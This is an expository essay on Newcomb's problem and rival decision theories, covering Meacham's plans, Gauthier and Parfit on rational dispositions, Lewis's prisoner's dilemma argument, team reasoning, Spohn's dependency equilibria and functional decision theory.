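Meacham found it arbitrary to give special weight to an agent's first beliefs, and preferred to use the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. Greene objects that this makes the causal version hard to apply. Suppose the predictor made its forecast at noon on July 1st, 2017. A one-boxing plan can influence the forecast only if she adopts it before then, but without any evidence she has no idea what the date is. If the predictor is almost perfect, she should take one box if she thinks there is more than about a 0.001 chance that it is before that noon. It is unclear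 where she could get this probability. The advice could also change if the forecast were made much earlier in history, though its date seems irrelevant to someone who wants to know whether one-boxers do better.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, compare Meacham's procedure with Wei Dai's updateless decision theory of 2009. They call the general method "policy selection", where a policy is a mapping from observations to acts. They argue that agents who select policies outperform agents who update on what they observe whenever the two methods disagree, because some policy always matches the choices an updating agent would make, but updating doesn't always lead to the best policy. This advantage applies to average results calculated before the observation, and doesn't guarantee a better result for an agent who has already made an unlucky observation.

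Meacham suggested extending the theory to coordination between people. A global strategy would assign a plan to every possible agent, and each agent would follow her part of the best one. However, each agent ranks these strategies by her own utilities. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players care only about their own money, each player's best global strategy has her defect while the other cooperates, so both defect. The extension produces cooperation only if the players already want the same outcome or if a further rule requires similar agents to have similar plans.

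Meacham admitted that his theories have counterintuitive consequences. In one example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Suppose an evening there is worth 1 to her if she doesn't drink and −10 if she does, staying at home is worth 0, and she gives herself an 80% chance of drinking if she goes. Going is then worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−10) = −7.8, so standard decision theory tells her to stay at home. Cohesive decision theory tells her to go, because it evaluates plans as if she were certain to follow them, and the best plan is to go and not drink, which is worth 1. A player who doubts that she will stick to a plan to take one box is in a similar position.

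The other case comes from Gibbard and Harper. Both boxes are transparent, so the player sees whether the million is there before she chooses. Under both EDT and CDT, she should take both boxes whatever she sees. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the plan of always taking both has an expected value of $11,000, while the plan of always taking only the first box has an expected value of $990,000. She can't do better by planning to take both only if the first box is empty, because Meacham assumes that the predictor would then leave it empty. Under the evidential version of his theory, she should therefore leave the $1,000 whatever she sees. Among 1,000 players who follow this plan, about ten will find the first box empty, take it anyway, and get nothing.

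## Does a good disposition make the act it produces rational?

Under Fisher's rule and Meacham's plans, the player should leave the visible $1,000 because the best disposition or plan includes leaving it. A two-boxer can agree that the disposition is best. To conclude that she should now take one box, she would also have to accept the bridging principle that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

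Gauthier defended this principle as part of an argument that self-interested people should act morally. Everyone gains from agreements in which each person gives up a little to benefit the others. Someone who means to break such agreements whenever it benefits her will find her intention hard to hide, so others will leave her out, and she would do better to be trustworthy. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarizes Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) as arguing that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards similar people, and that once someone has it, it is rational for her to act on it, even when another choice would leave her better off.

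### Coconuts and robbers

Derek Parfit agreed that such dispositions can be worth having but denied that this makes the acts rational. His *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) describes two people on a desert island who can each see how the other is disposed to act. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb unless the other serves him. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats whatever the consequences, and he succeeds. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The bridging principle implies that it is rational to refuse and die.

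Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. The man no longer believes this, so he may hand over the coconut. Parfit therefore changed the story. In the new version, ignoring threats saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Acquiring the disposition did make his life go better, so Gauthier's revised rule again requires him to keep the coconut and die. Parfit sees no reason for him to act on a disposition merely because it was once useful.

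Gauthier could require instead that having the disposition benefit the agent at the time he acts on it. The man could then give up the coconut, but Gauthier would lose his argument for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but it often does nothing for them later, when they could break it quickly and in secret.

Even this version has implausible results. In a case that Parfit adapts from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. The robber sees him take it and will soon leave. Meanwhile the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Being insane benefits him while he does these things, so they count as rational under every version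 of the principle. It seems much more natural to say that taking the drug was rational but his acts under its influence were not.

### The two-boxer's answer to "why ain'cha rich?"

Two-boxers use the same distinction to explain why they end up poorer. Lewis argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that they never had a choice about the million, because it was not there when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". *Why one-box?*, an imaginary dialogue on the discussion forum LessWrong, turns this into a rule that a decision gets credit only for the winnings it causes. The one-boxer won her million because of the kind of person she was when the predictor examined her, and her decision cost her $1,000.

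Lewis wanted to know whether one-boxers had to accept this answer. If they did, they should be able to imagine a predictor who makes *them* poor for being rational. So he supposed that the predictor changes sides and leaves a million only for people who make whichever choice EDT condemns. Let a be the player's probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and b the probability given that she takes both. There are three possibilities:

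- If a exceeds b by more than 0.001, EDT condemns taking both. The predictor then rewards taking both, so b is close to 1 and a is close to 0.
- If a exceeds b by less than 0.001, or not at all, EDT condemns taking one. The predictor then rewards taking one, so a is close to 1 and b is close to 0.
- If a exceeds b by exactly 0.001, EDT condemns neither. The predictor then never leaves a million, so a and b are equal.

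Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such game can exist. The predictor makes a choice rational under EDT by announcing that he will reward it. Lewis concluded that one-boxers can consistently reject his answer, and he called the result a standoff. Horgan later said much the same about the dispute over counterfactuals. Bales (2018) also argues in *Richness and rationality* that comparing the two sides' winnings doesn't settle the matter.

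The proof assumes that the player's choice is still evidence about the million. When both boxes are transparent, the choice is no longer evidence, so followers of EDT also predictably end up with $1,000. As Greene points out, someone with a different theory could then ask them why they aren't rich. One-boxers who ask two-boxers this question therefore need a better theory than EDT.

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to turn the complaint into a general principle in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, which describes a two-boxer, Rachel, and a one-boxer, Irene. He thought a rational person should never envy another person's mere choice, since she could have made it herself. Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, replied that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice, but would like to have had Irene's disposition when the predictor examined her and then to take both boxes.

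Chappell added that being irrational can clearly benefit someone, for example if a demon tortures everyone above some minimum level of rationality. A commenter objected that the demon punishes people for how they think, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they would do. This objection works well against the demon example, but not against threats like the one over the coconut, which Chappell also discusses. The man with the bomb, too, responds to what his neighbour would do, and refusing him still seems disastrous.

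### Testing theories like medicines

Greene gives the most careful argument that results should count. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacologist, who varies a treatment, controls for everything else and measures what happens. The decision theorist's experiments are imaginary, but the theorist still has to decide what to vary.

He illustrates this with James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem. On Friday, a rich psychologist predicts whether you will refuse a thousand-dollar bill on Monday, and he deposits $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expects you to refuse. On Monday he stops you on your way to the bank, holds out the bill and explains all this. If we vary only the act, the deposit stays the same and everyone is $1,000 better off accepting. If we instead vary which decision theory people follow, early enough to affect the prediction, those whose theory tells them to refuse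 usually get the million.

Greene also controls for false beliefs and limited ability to calculate. He excludes cases where the reward depends on the theory itself, because a demon who kills followers of CDT doesn't discredit CDT, just as poisoning the patients who received a flu treatment wouldn't discredit the treatment. Joyce's psychologist isn't excluded, because he rewards a predicted refusal whatever reasoning leads to it. Greene concludes that two-boxers shouldn't say that the psychologist rewards irrationality as such, but should accept that rational people end up poorer.

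Varying the theory a person follows gives the one-boxer's answer, so the argument depends on why we should vary theories. Greene's reason is that false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all keep a person from her goals, and it would be odd if her rationality did so too. Spohn seems to have had a similar thought when he came to find Lewis's answer self-pitying. But a two-boxer can accept that rationality sometimes keeps people from their goals. Parfit points out that crazy reasoning can be in someone's interests without becoming good reasoning, and he thinks the same is true of acts.

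Even some two-boxers reject causal decision theory in a case where its followers do badly. In Spencer and Wells's example, a player can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one box, he put $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so at least one has a causal expected value of $50 or more, and the theory never recommends the envelope. Its followers nearly always choose an empty box. Spencer and Wells think the player must take the envelope, though they would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their verdict agrees with Greene's test, but they don't explain it by comparing how rich people end up.

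*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) gives a reason to judge ways of deliberating instead of single acts. A farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. The neighbour will help him only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return, but he is moving to Florida after the harvest and will gain nothing by keeping his word. If he always chooses the act with the best consequences from then on, he knows that he won't help, so he can't give a sincere assurance and has to harvest alone. Gauthier thinks a way of deliberating is rational if using it serves the agent's aim best, taking into account the acts it makes possible as well as those it recommends.

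Gauthier applies this to Kavka's toxin. For a million dollars, it would be worth spending a miserable night strapped to a couch, with a timed tube to make sure you drank the toxin. Gauthier argues that making up your mind to drink is an easier way to get the same money. Kavka's supporters think drinking is mad, but Gauthier thinks it mad "not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

### A thousand-dollar bill on Monday

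Suppose a woman trained herself years ago to refuse offers like the psychologist's, and that he is right 99% of the time. On Monday she checks her account and knows whether the million is there. He then holds out the bill. Nobody else is watching, and she will never meet another predictor. Refusing costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing further. The versions of the bridging principle that Parfit distinguished give different results:

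| It is rational to act on a disposition if... | Refuse the bill when the million is there? | Refuse the bill when the account is empty? | Refuse the coconut when the disposition once saved your life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| you reasonably expected to gain by acquiring it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| you have reason to think that you did gain by acquiring it | Yes | No | Yes |
| having it benefits you now | No | No | No |

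Any version of the principle that supports refusing the bill also supports dying over the coconut. A one-boxer could try to limit the principle to promises and predictions, but this wouldn't exclude the coconut case, because the man with the bomb also acts on a prediction.

Under Gauthier's 1994 rule, an agent should keep a commitment only if she expects to be better off than if she had never made one. This gives the same answers about the bill as the middle row. With the million in her account, the woman refuses the bill, since she would otherwise probably have had only $1,000. With an empty account, she takes it. But a psychologist could also foresee that, and if he makes the deposit only for people who would refuse even with an empty account, she won't get the million.

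Gauthier saw the same difficulty with the farmers. Suppose that helping each other has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. Mutual help has an expected value of 6.4, so he would like to promise it. Under Gauthier's rule, he will keep his word only if he is lucky. His neighbour then expects 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping him and 9 from harvesting alone, so she won't help. Gauthier had previously defended keeping commitments even after bad luck, but he gave this up because someone who carries out a plan she knows has failed is no longer serving her aim. He partly solved the problem by letting agents adopt general policies, whose overall gains can justify an occasional costly act, but this doesn't help a woman who meets the psychologist only once.

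The two-boxer takes the bill in both cases, but she also has to accept that before Friday she should have been willing to pay up to $979,000, the difference in value between the two dispositions, to become a person who would do what she considers irrational on Monday. Parfit accepts this kind of strange consequence. He says that on the ordinary theory of self-interest people should also acquire useful dispositions, and that this theory differs from Gauthier's only about whether the resulting acts are rational. The two theories differ about what the woman should do if she can still decide, but only about how to judge her if her training has left her unable to accept the bill.

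### Arguments that assume their conclusion

Gauthier's original argument began with the ordinary theory that an act is rational if it can be expected to be best for the agent. Believing Gauthier's own theory would be better for the agent, so by the ordinary theory she should believe it, and he concluded that his theory was true. Parfit reports an objection by Shelly Kagan. The two theories are incompatible, so if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the ordinary theory is false, its implications about what to believe don't matter. Gauthier also can't drop the ordinary theory and rely on the benefits of believing his own. A demon might reward people for believing that rational people must be called Bertie and wear a pink bow tie, but the reward wouldn't make the belief true.

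Parfit's examples are less circular, because most people's judgments about coconuts and madmen don't come from a view about Newcomb's problem. The madman case shows that the principle can't cover every useful disposition. It may still hold for ways of deliberating, since the drugged man isn't deliberating, although Gauthier was willing to call the drugged man's acts rational. The coconut case is a more serious problem for Greene. If a theory that ignores threats does best on average against such a neighbour, he has to say that following it is rational even when it leads to death. He could reply that this seems absurd only because we look at the case after the bad luck has happened, as a two-boxer looks at the boxes after the forecast.

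Gauthier answers Parfit's point about useful beliefs by saying that beliefs must meet a standard, truth, that doesn't depend on how people arrive at them. He denies that single acts have a similar standard, so he thinks they can be rational only if they come from a good way of deliberating. A two-boxer will reply that single acts can be judged by what they would bring about. But that is causal decision theory's own standard, and Gauthier's denial already contains most of the bridging principle.

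## Can reasoning as a member of a group justify taking one box?

Gauthier's farmers each look for a reason of their own to keep an agreement. They could also ask what they should do together, and the answer would be to help each other with the harvest. If similar reasoning works for Newcomb's problem, a player could leave the visible $1,000 as her part in a joint plan with the predictor. Lewis's argument that Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma are the same problem makes this idea less strange.

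### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, puts two prisoners in separate rooms, each with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A prisoner who takes the box keeps the money. If he leaves it, he gains nothing by doing so, but his partner receives $1,000,000. Lewis calls taking the thousand "ratting", because he considers it rational. Three statements describe each prisoner's position:

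1. I can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. I may also get $1,000,000, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you leave your $1,000.

The first two statements are also true of a player who faces Newcomb's boxes. Instead of the third, she would say that she gets the million if and only if the predictor foresaw that she would leave her $1,000. Lewis turns this into statement 3 by removing details that make no difference to her decision:

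- The forecast need not come first. An early forecast is one way to make sure that her choice can't affect it, but a later one would do as well if she still couldn't affect it.
- Nobody needs to make a forecast at all, as long as the million depends on some process whose result could support one. A computer could simply send a pulse to a machine that pays out.
- One such process is simulation, in which somebody copies the player, puts the copy in a copy of her situation and watches what it takes. The copy could be a duplicate made atom by atom, or a pattern of beads on an abacus.
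- The copy can be a poor one.
- The easiest poor copy to find is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

The last step gives statement 3, so each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem in which his partner's choice plays the part of the forecast.

EDT and CDT can disagree even if your partner is a poor copy of you. Let a be the probability that he cooperates (leaves his thousand) if you do, and b the probability that he cooperates if you defect. His choice then matches yours with probability a if you cooperate and 1 − b if you defect. Lewis shows that EDT and CDT disagree whenever the average of these two probabilities exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With these prizes the threshold is 0.5005, the same as in Newcomb's problem. Suppose you think your partner is 60% likely to cooperate if you do and 55% likely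 if you don't. The average is only 0.525, but cooperating has an evidential value of $600,000 and defecting one of $551,000.

Lewis concluded that people who one-box because one-boxers usually get the million hold the same opinion as people who cooperate because cooperators usually have cooperative partners. Two-boxers and defectors also share an opinion, and Lewis agreed with them. He would take the thousand no matter how alike the prisoners were. Because prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life, he also used the proof to answer critics who refuse to trust their intuitions about far-fetched predictors.

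### Which dilemmas, and which predictors?

Jordan Howard Sobel argued in 1985 that some prisoner's dilemmas are not Newcomb problems, because two prisoners can be nearly certain to act alike without either choice being evidence of the other. Suppose that each will defect with probability 0.99, and that you know this about your partner from his own record, which is independent of yours. You will then act alike about 98% of the time. But your partner has a 1% chance of cooperating whether you cooperate or not, so EDT and CDT both recommend defecting. A predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody can be accurate in the same way. Psychological twins are different, because a twin who found himself cooperating would have reason to expect the other to cooperate too.

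Lewis had partly allowed for this in a footnote. He accepted that EDT and CDT agree when the partner is too unlike you, though he was still willing to call the case a version of Newcomb's problem. Sobel's point therefore limits how often the theories disagree in real prisoner's dilemmas, but it doesn't affect the proof for players who regard their choices as connected.

José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 that players who are confident of acting alike aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because they can't take seriously the two outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. But the proof doesn't require great confidence, and with an average of 0.525, all four outcomes remain possible.

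The proof starts from two prisoners and shows that each faces a predictor. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, went in the other direction and treated the predictor as the second player. He held that some versions of Newcomb's problem, but not all, are prisoner's dilemmas between the two. In those versions, taking both boxes and predicting this make an equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone, yet both sides would prefer one-boxing and a forecast of one-boxing. The player certainly would, since she would have $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. For the predictor, it depends on what he wants:

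| What the predictor wants | Does he prefer a correct forecast of one box to a correct forecast of both? |
|---|---|
| Only to be right | No, he doesn't care which |
| Only to keep the million | No, he prefers the empty box |
| Mainly to be right, but he likes rewarding people who leave the thousand | Yes |
| To see the thousand left, though he would rather not pay | Yes |

Only a predictor of the last kind faces a temptation like the player's. Suppose that seeing her leave the $1,000 is worth $2,000,000 to him. Filling the box costs him $1,000,000, so he does better by leaving it empty whatever she does. But he would still rather fill the box and have her take one box than leave it empty and have her take both, so this is a full prisoner's dilemma. His record is then puzzling, because he has a reason to leave the box empty even for people he knows will one-box.

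*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* uses the comparison to explain why both answers seem plausible. It argues that Nozick's story doesn't make clear whether the game happens once or repeats indefinitely, and that the player should take both boxes in a single game and one box in an indefinite series. It also argues that the predictor's success is unsurprising because two players in a symmetric game will behave alike. But in a single game this means that everyone takes both boxes and the predictor expects it, so his success is no evidence that a one-boxer would find the million. In the repeated game, causal decision theorists already accept one-boxing, as they do when Mackie's seer learns from previous rounds. Neither version supports taking one box in the disputed case.

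### Hurley's explanation of the one-boxer's intuition

In 1991 the philosopher Susan Hurley asked why evidential advice looks attractive in some cases and foolish in others. Many people think it sensible to cooperate with a similar partner or to take one box, but hardly anyone would give up a harmless pleasure to get good news about a gene. The evidential reasoning is equally good in all of these cases, so something else must account for the difference.

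Hurley suggested that the cases in which one-boxing is attractive are those in which we think cooperation is possible. Two prisoners have a collective causal power over an outcome they agree on, because together they can ensure that both get the million. This power is causal in the ordinary sense, as when two people carry a piano upstairs and neither has to treat his own lifting as evidence that the other is lifting. The smoker has no such power, because a gene can't cooperate with him.

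According to Hurley, people who face the boxes naturally assume that they and the predictor have a similar power together, which may be why one-boxing appeals to them. She thought this assumption was unwarranted, so her argument explains the one-boxer's intuition without endorsing it.

The assumption is true only if the predictor prefers the outcome in which the player takes one box and gets the million, and puts the money in the box as his part of a common plan. The first condition excludes the two kinds of predictor who answer "no" in the table. A predictor who simply likes rewarding one-boxers doesn't meet the second, because he responds only to what he foresees. He would also pay a player who left the thousand because she disliked carrying cash. Nozick's story contains no agreement that the predictor will fill the box and the player will leave the thousand. If it did, a two-boxer who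 keeps her promises might leave the thousand too.

In Hurley's explanation, it matters that another prisoner stands to gain from a joint plan and a computer does not. Lewis's proof leaves this out, because he treats it as an inessential detail whether the million depends on another prisoner or on a pulse from a computer. He is right if the dispute is between EDT and CDT, since both calculate with the probability of the million regardless of who or what provides it. But on Hurley's explanation, a person could consistently cooperate with a fellow prisoner and take both boxes when the million depends on a computer, although Lewis would say that her two choices express different opinions about one problem.

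One could test this explanation. If people one-box because they partly think of the predictor as a partner, one-boxing should appeal to them less when the predictor is obviously a machine with no interests. If it appeals to them just as much, some other explanation is better. They may suspect a hidden trapdoor, or they may think, as a defender of Horgan could, that a good predictor responds to their reasoning in a way that a gene doesn't.

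### Asking what "we" should do

Even for the prisoners, what they can do together doesn't settle what each should do. Each controls only his own half of the plan and gains $1,000 by taking the money, whatever the other does. Concluding that each should do his part because together they can carry out the plan requires a theory on which people may reason as members of a group.

The economists Robert Sugden, in a 1993 article, and Michael Bacharach, in "Beyond Individual Choice" (2006), developed such a theory, called team reasoning. An individual reasoner asks what she should do, given what the other person will probably do, whereas a team reasoner looks for the combination of acts that is best for the group and then does her part in it.

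The game Hi-Lo shows why one might want to reason as a member of a group. Two players separately choose "high" or "low". Each gets 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and nothing if their choices differ. Choosing high seems the only sensible choice. But for an individual reasoner, it is best only if she expects the other player to choose high, and he faces the same problem. Both choosing low is also an equilibrium, because neither would gain by switching alone. A team reasoner doesn't need to guess what the other player will do, since she can see that both choosing high is best for the two of them.

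Team reasoning also supports cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that joint cooperation gives each player 2, joint defection gives each 1, and if only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the team wants the highest average, it ranks joint cooperation (2) above the mixed outcomes (1.5) and joint defection (1). Bacharach also allowed for the chance that the other person isn't reasoning as a team member. Let w be the probability that each player reasons this way, and suppose that anyone who doesn't will defect. If team reasoners cooperate, the expected average payoff is 1 + w, and if they defect, it is 1. The team should therefore want its members to cooperate even when w is small, although a member who cooperates gets 1 less than she would by defecting. Sugden, by contrast, thought that a member has reason to do her part only if she has some assurance that the others will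 do theirs.

Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, object that defenders of team reasoning still have to say when a rational person should reason this way instead of looking for her own best reply. Bacharach's answer was largely psychological. He thought people tend to think in terms of "we" when they see that they share an interest in an outcome they can't secure alone. This may well explain why people cooperate, but it doesn't show that a prisoner who thinks in terms of "I" has made a mistake.

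Team reasoning gives even less support to one-boxing. A psychologist who predicts the player's choice asks what she will do, not what the two of them should do, so on Sugden's view the player has no assurance that anyone else is reasoning as a member of her team. Someone could stipulate a predictor who does ask what the two of them should do and cares about the outcome, but he would then be a partner, and the player could cooperate with him for the same reasons as with any other partner.

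### Cooperation without a team

Spohn wanted to show that cooperation can be rational for an individual. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) starts from a prisoner's dilemma that two people play a known number of times. Defecting is best in the last round, so nothing they do in the round before can encourage later cooperation, and defecting is best there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so perfectly rational players never cooperate. Spohn thought this result refuted the theory of rationality behind it, and he came to think that the error was in how the theory treats the single game.

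Lawrence Davis (1977) had already offered a quick argument for cooperating in the single game. Two rational people in the same situation will act in the same way, he argued, so only joint cooperation and joint defection can happen, and both people prefer joint cooperation. Spohn agrees that rational players may cooperate, but he thinks this argument assumes too much. Two people who think defection is rational will also act alike, so their acting alike doesn't establish which act is rational. The argument also doesn't apply when the players' situations differ.

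Spohn's alternative changes what counts as an equilibrium. In the standard Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given the other's, and their choices are independent. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium allows the choices to depend on each other. A device picks a pair of acts at random and tells each player only her own part, and the result is an equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. Cooperation is still not an equilibrium for the prisoners, because a player told to cooperate would always gain 1 by defecting.

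In Spohn's dependency equilibrium, each player expects the other's act to vary with her own. Call the players Ann and Bob, and let P be a probability distribution over the pairs of acts that they might perform. Ann's utility when she does x and Bob does y is u(x, y). P is a dependency equilibrium if, for every act x that Ann performs with positive probability and every alternative x′:

Σ P(y | x) × u(x, y) ≥ Σ P(y | x′) × u(x′, y)

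The sums run over Bob's possible acts, and a matching condition must hold for Bob. Each side of the inequality is the value EDT assigns to an act, so neither player has another act with a higher expected payoff conditional on performing it.

The payoffs are the same as before, with Ann's first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

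With a and b as before, cooperating is worth 2a to Ann and defecting is worth 3b + (1 − b), or 1 + 2b, so cooperating is at least as good when a − b is 0.5 or more. This is Lewis's threshold in another form. His thousand corresponds to 1 here and his million to 2, so r is 0.5 and the average probability of a match has to be at least 0.75. A resemblance strong enough for Lewis's payoffs can therefore be too weak for these.

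Spohn found a family of symmetric equilibria for this game. Let s be the probability that each player cooperates. In each equilibrium, a is (1 + s)/2 and b is s/2, so a exceeds b by 0.5 and both acts are worth 1 + s. If s is 0.5, for example, both players cooperate with probability 0.375, both defect with probability 0.375, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.125. Both acts are then worth 1.5. There are also asymmetric equilibria, and in the most extreme, one player's expected payoff is 2 and the other's is 1.

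Joint cooperation is the case in which s is 1. Ann's defecting then has probability zero, so the probability of what Bob does given that she defects is undefined. Spohn solves this by approaching certainty through distributions that give every pair of acts a positive probability. Suppose that both cooperate with probability 0.9898, both defect with probability 0.01, and each mixed outcome has probability 0.0001. Cooperating is then worth almost exactly 2 to Ann, and defecting is worth (3 × 0.0001 + 1 × 0.01)/0.0101, or about 1.02. As the probability of joint defection approaches zero, and the mixed outcomes become ever rarer relative to it, these values approach 2 and 1. Cooperating remains better, so joint cooperation qualifies. More generally, Spohn proves that a combination of acts qualifies whenever it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium.

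However, other sequences of distributions also approach joint cooperation. Suppose that each player cooperates but slips into defecting 1% of the time, independently of the other. Bob then cooperates 99% of the time even when Ann defects, so defecting is worth 2.98 to her, and this approaches 3 as the slips become rarer. Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. Two pairs of players could therefore both be certain to cooperate, while only one pair has beliefs that make cooperation best. For cooperation to be best, Ann must think Bob would be at least 50% likely to defect if she did. Spohn and colleagues make this clearer by using a kind of probability, due to Karl Popper, that is defined even on conditions with probability zero.

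Dependency equilibria can also be very bad for the players. Joint defection remains an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. In Hi-Lo, two players can each be sure that the other will choose the opposite of whatever she chooses, so both expect nothing and neither can do better by choosing differently. Dependency equilibria therefore make cooperation rationally possible but not required. Spohn and colleagues point out that it would be required if rational players had to choose an equilibrium for which no alternative equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for another. But a player who follows that rule is considering what is good for both players, which is close to what a team reasoner considers.

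### What could connect the two choices?

Spohn recalls in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* that he thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 and dismissed them as nonsense. If Ann chooses first and Bob sees what she did, his choice can depend on hers. Her choice could also depend on his only if there were a causal loop.

Spohn later concluded that a common cause could serve the same purpose. Hans Reichenbach's principle is that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, something else causes both. Spohn's reflexive decision graphs allow for such a cause because they include the state of mind behind each act, and two people's states of mind can influence each other before either acts. Spohn and colleagues give the example of two criminals who have committed many crimes together. They come to expect their choices to be correlated,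 and need not give up this expectation when the police separate them.

The example alone doesn't justify cooperating. A shared career that shaped both criminals is like the unspecified common cause in Eells's graph of Newcomb's problem, so by Spohn's own method each of them should defect. Their choices stay correlated under that method only if one criminal's decision influences the other's state of mind. That could happen if they discussed such offers before their arrest and each could see whether the other had really made up his mind, but not if they first heard of the offer in their cells.

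Spohn adds that the players are free to break the connection and defect, or to maintain it and have a justification for cooperating. This is a problem for him, because if Ann can break the connection in her cell without Bob noticing, she gains 1 by doing so. Game theorists usually solve this problem with penalties. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten let Ann announce that she will cooperate if Bob commits himself too, then let Bob commit himself, and assume that anyone who breaks such a commitment is penalized. Spohn hopes that his account of commitment can do without the penalty, but he then needs players who won't reconsider, as he does in the toxin puzzle.

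Dependency equilibria apply to Newcomb's problem more easily than team reasoning does, because the predictor doesn't have to share an aim with the player. If he wants only to be right, correctly forecasting one box is as good for him as correctly forecasting both, and it is better for her, so by Spohn's result that outcome is a dependency equilibrium. It would not be one if he wanted only to keep the million, because he can guarantee that by leaving the box empty, and no player's expected payoff in a dependency equilibrium is lower than what that player can guarantee. But the player still needs a reason to think that the forecast is correlated with her decision, and by Spohn's method she has one only if she had already decided when the predictor examined her.

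## How close do these theories come to intervening on a decision function?

Spohn's player has to decide early because his graphs contain only ordinary causes, which come before their effects. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) drops this condition, as does functional decision theory (FDT), which followed in 2017. In both, the agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure gave a different answer everywhere it is computed. Several older arguments for one-boxing come close to this idea, but some are closer to its recommendations than to its method.

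### Chewing gum and binding resolutions

Nozick had asked one-boxers why they ignore dominance with the boxes but respect it with an inherited disease. Yudkowsky took up the question with a story about chewing gum, because readers know that smoking really does cause cancer. In his story, one gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also fond of gum, while gum itself gives a little protection:

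| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing is better with or without the gene, but a friend would still be alarmed to hear that you had taken it up. (Yudkowsky also gives overall death rates of 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else. These don't fit the table, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%, but his argument needs only a strong correlation.)

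Now suppose people could make resolutions they were unable to reconsider. A causal decision theorist who expected to meet the predictor would resolve to take one box, because her resolution would influence the forecast. She would see no point in resolving to avoid gum, because that would not change whether she has the gene. So CDT itself treats the two cases differently if the agent can choose early enough.

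This test works only before the predictor makes the forecast. If the predictor made it before she was born, she has no more reason to resolve to take one box than to resolve not to chew gum. So the test supports a theory of dispositions like Fisher's as much as it supports Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky goes further by treating the decision as the output of a computation. His causal graphs also represent uncertainty about the outputs of several correlated computations, including the agent's. He argues that an agent who uses these graphs will take one box, chew the gum and, in some circumstances, cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

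### Two calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If both work properly, both show 7336, though neither influences the other. If the sum were different, both displays would be different too. They say that when two systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it.

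If two calculators both happen to be pink, their colors aren't linked in this way. If the buyer in Paris had chosen a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case, since a clerk who copies down what a calculator shows would have written something else if it had shown something else. A predictor who models the player well enough to work out her decision is like the second calculator. If he sometimes errs, the connection is weaker but remains.

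To state the rule, let P be the agent's probabilities, G her graph of what depends on what, x what she has observed, and V the value of the outcome. E(V | ...) is the expected value under the stated condition, do(...) marks an intervention, and "argmax" picks the act a that makes the expected value highest:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

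On the right of the second line, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the agent's graph that stands for the output of this same rule on these inputs. Like the sum of 6288 and 1048, it has a definite value that she may not have worked out yet. The formulas differ in two ways. A CDT agent intervenes on a single physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on an output that may appear in many places. A CDT agent also updates her probabilities on what she sees, while an FDT agent uses what she sees to determine which output to intervene on.

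For Newcomb's problem, the graph has these arrows:

- output of the function → act
- output of the function → forecast
- forecast → contents of the opaque box
- act → payout
- contents of the opaque box → payout

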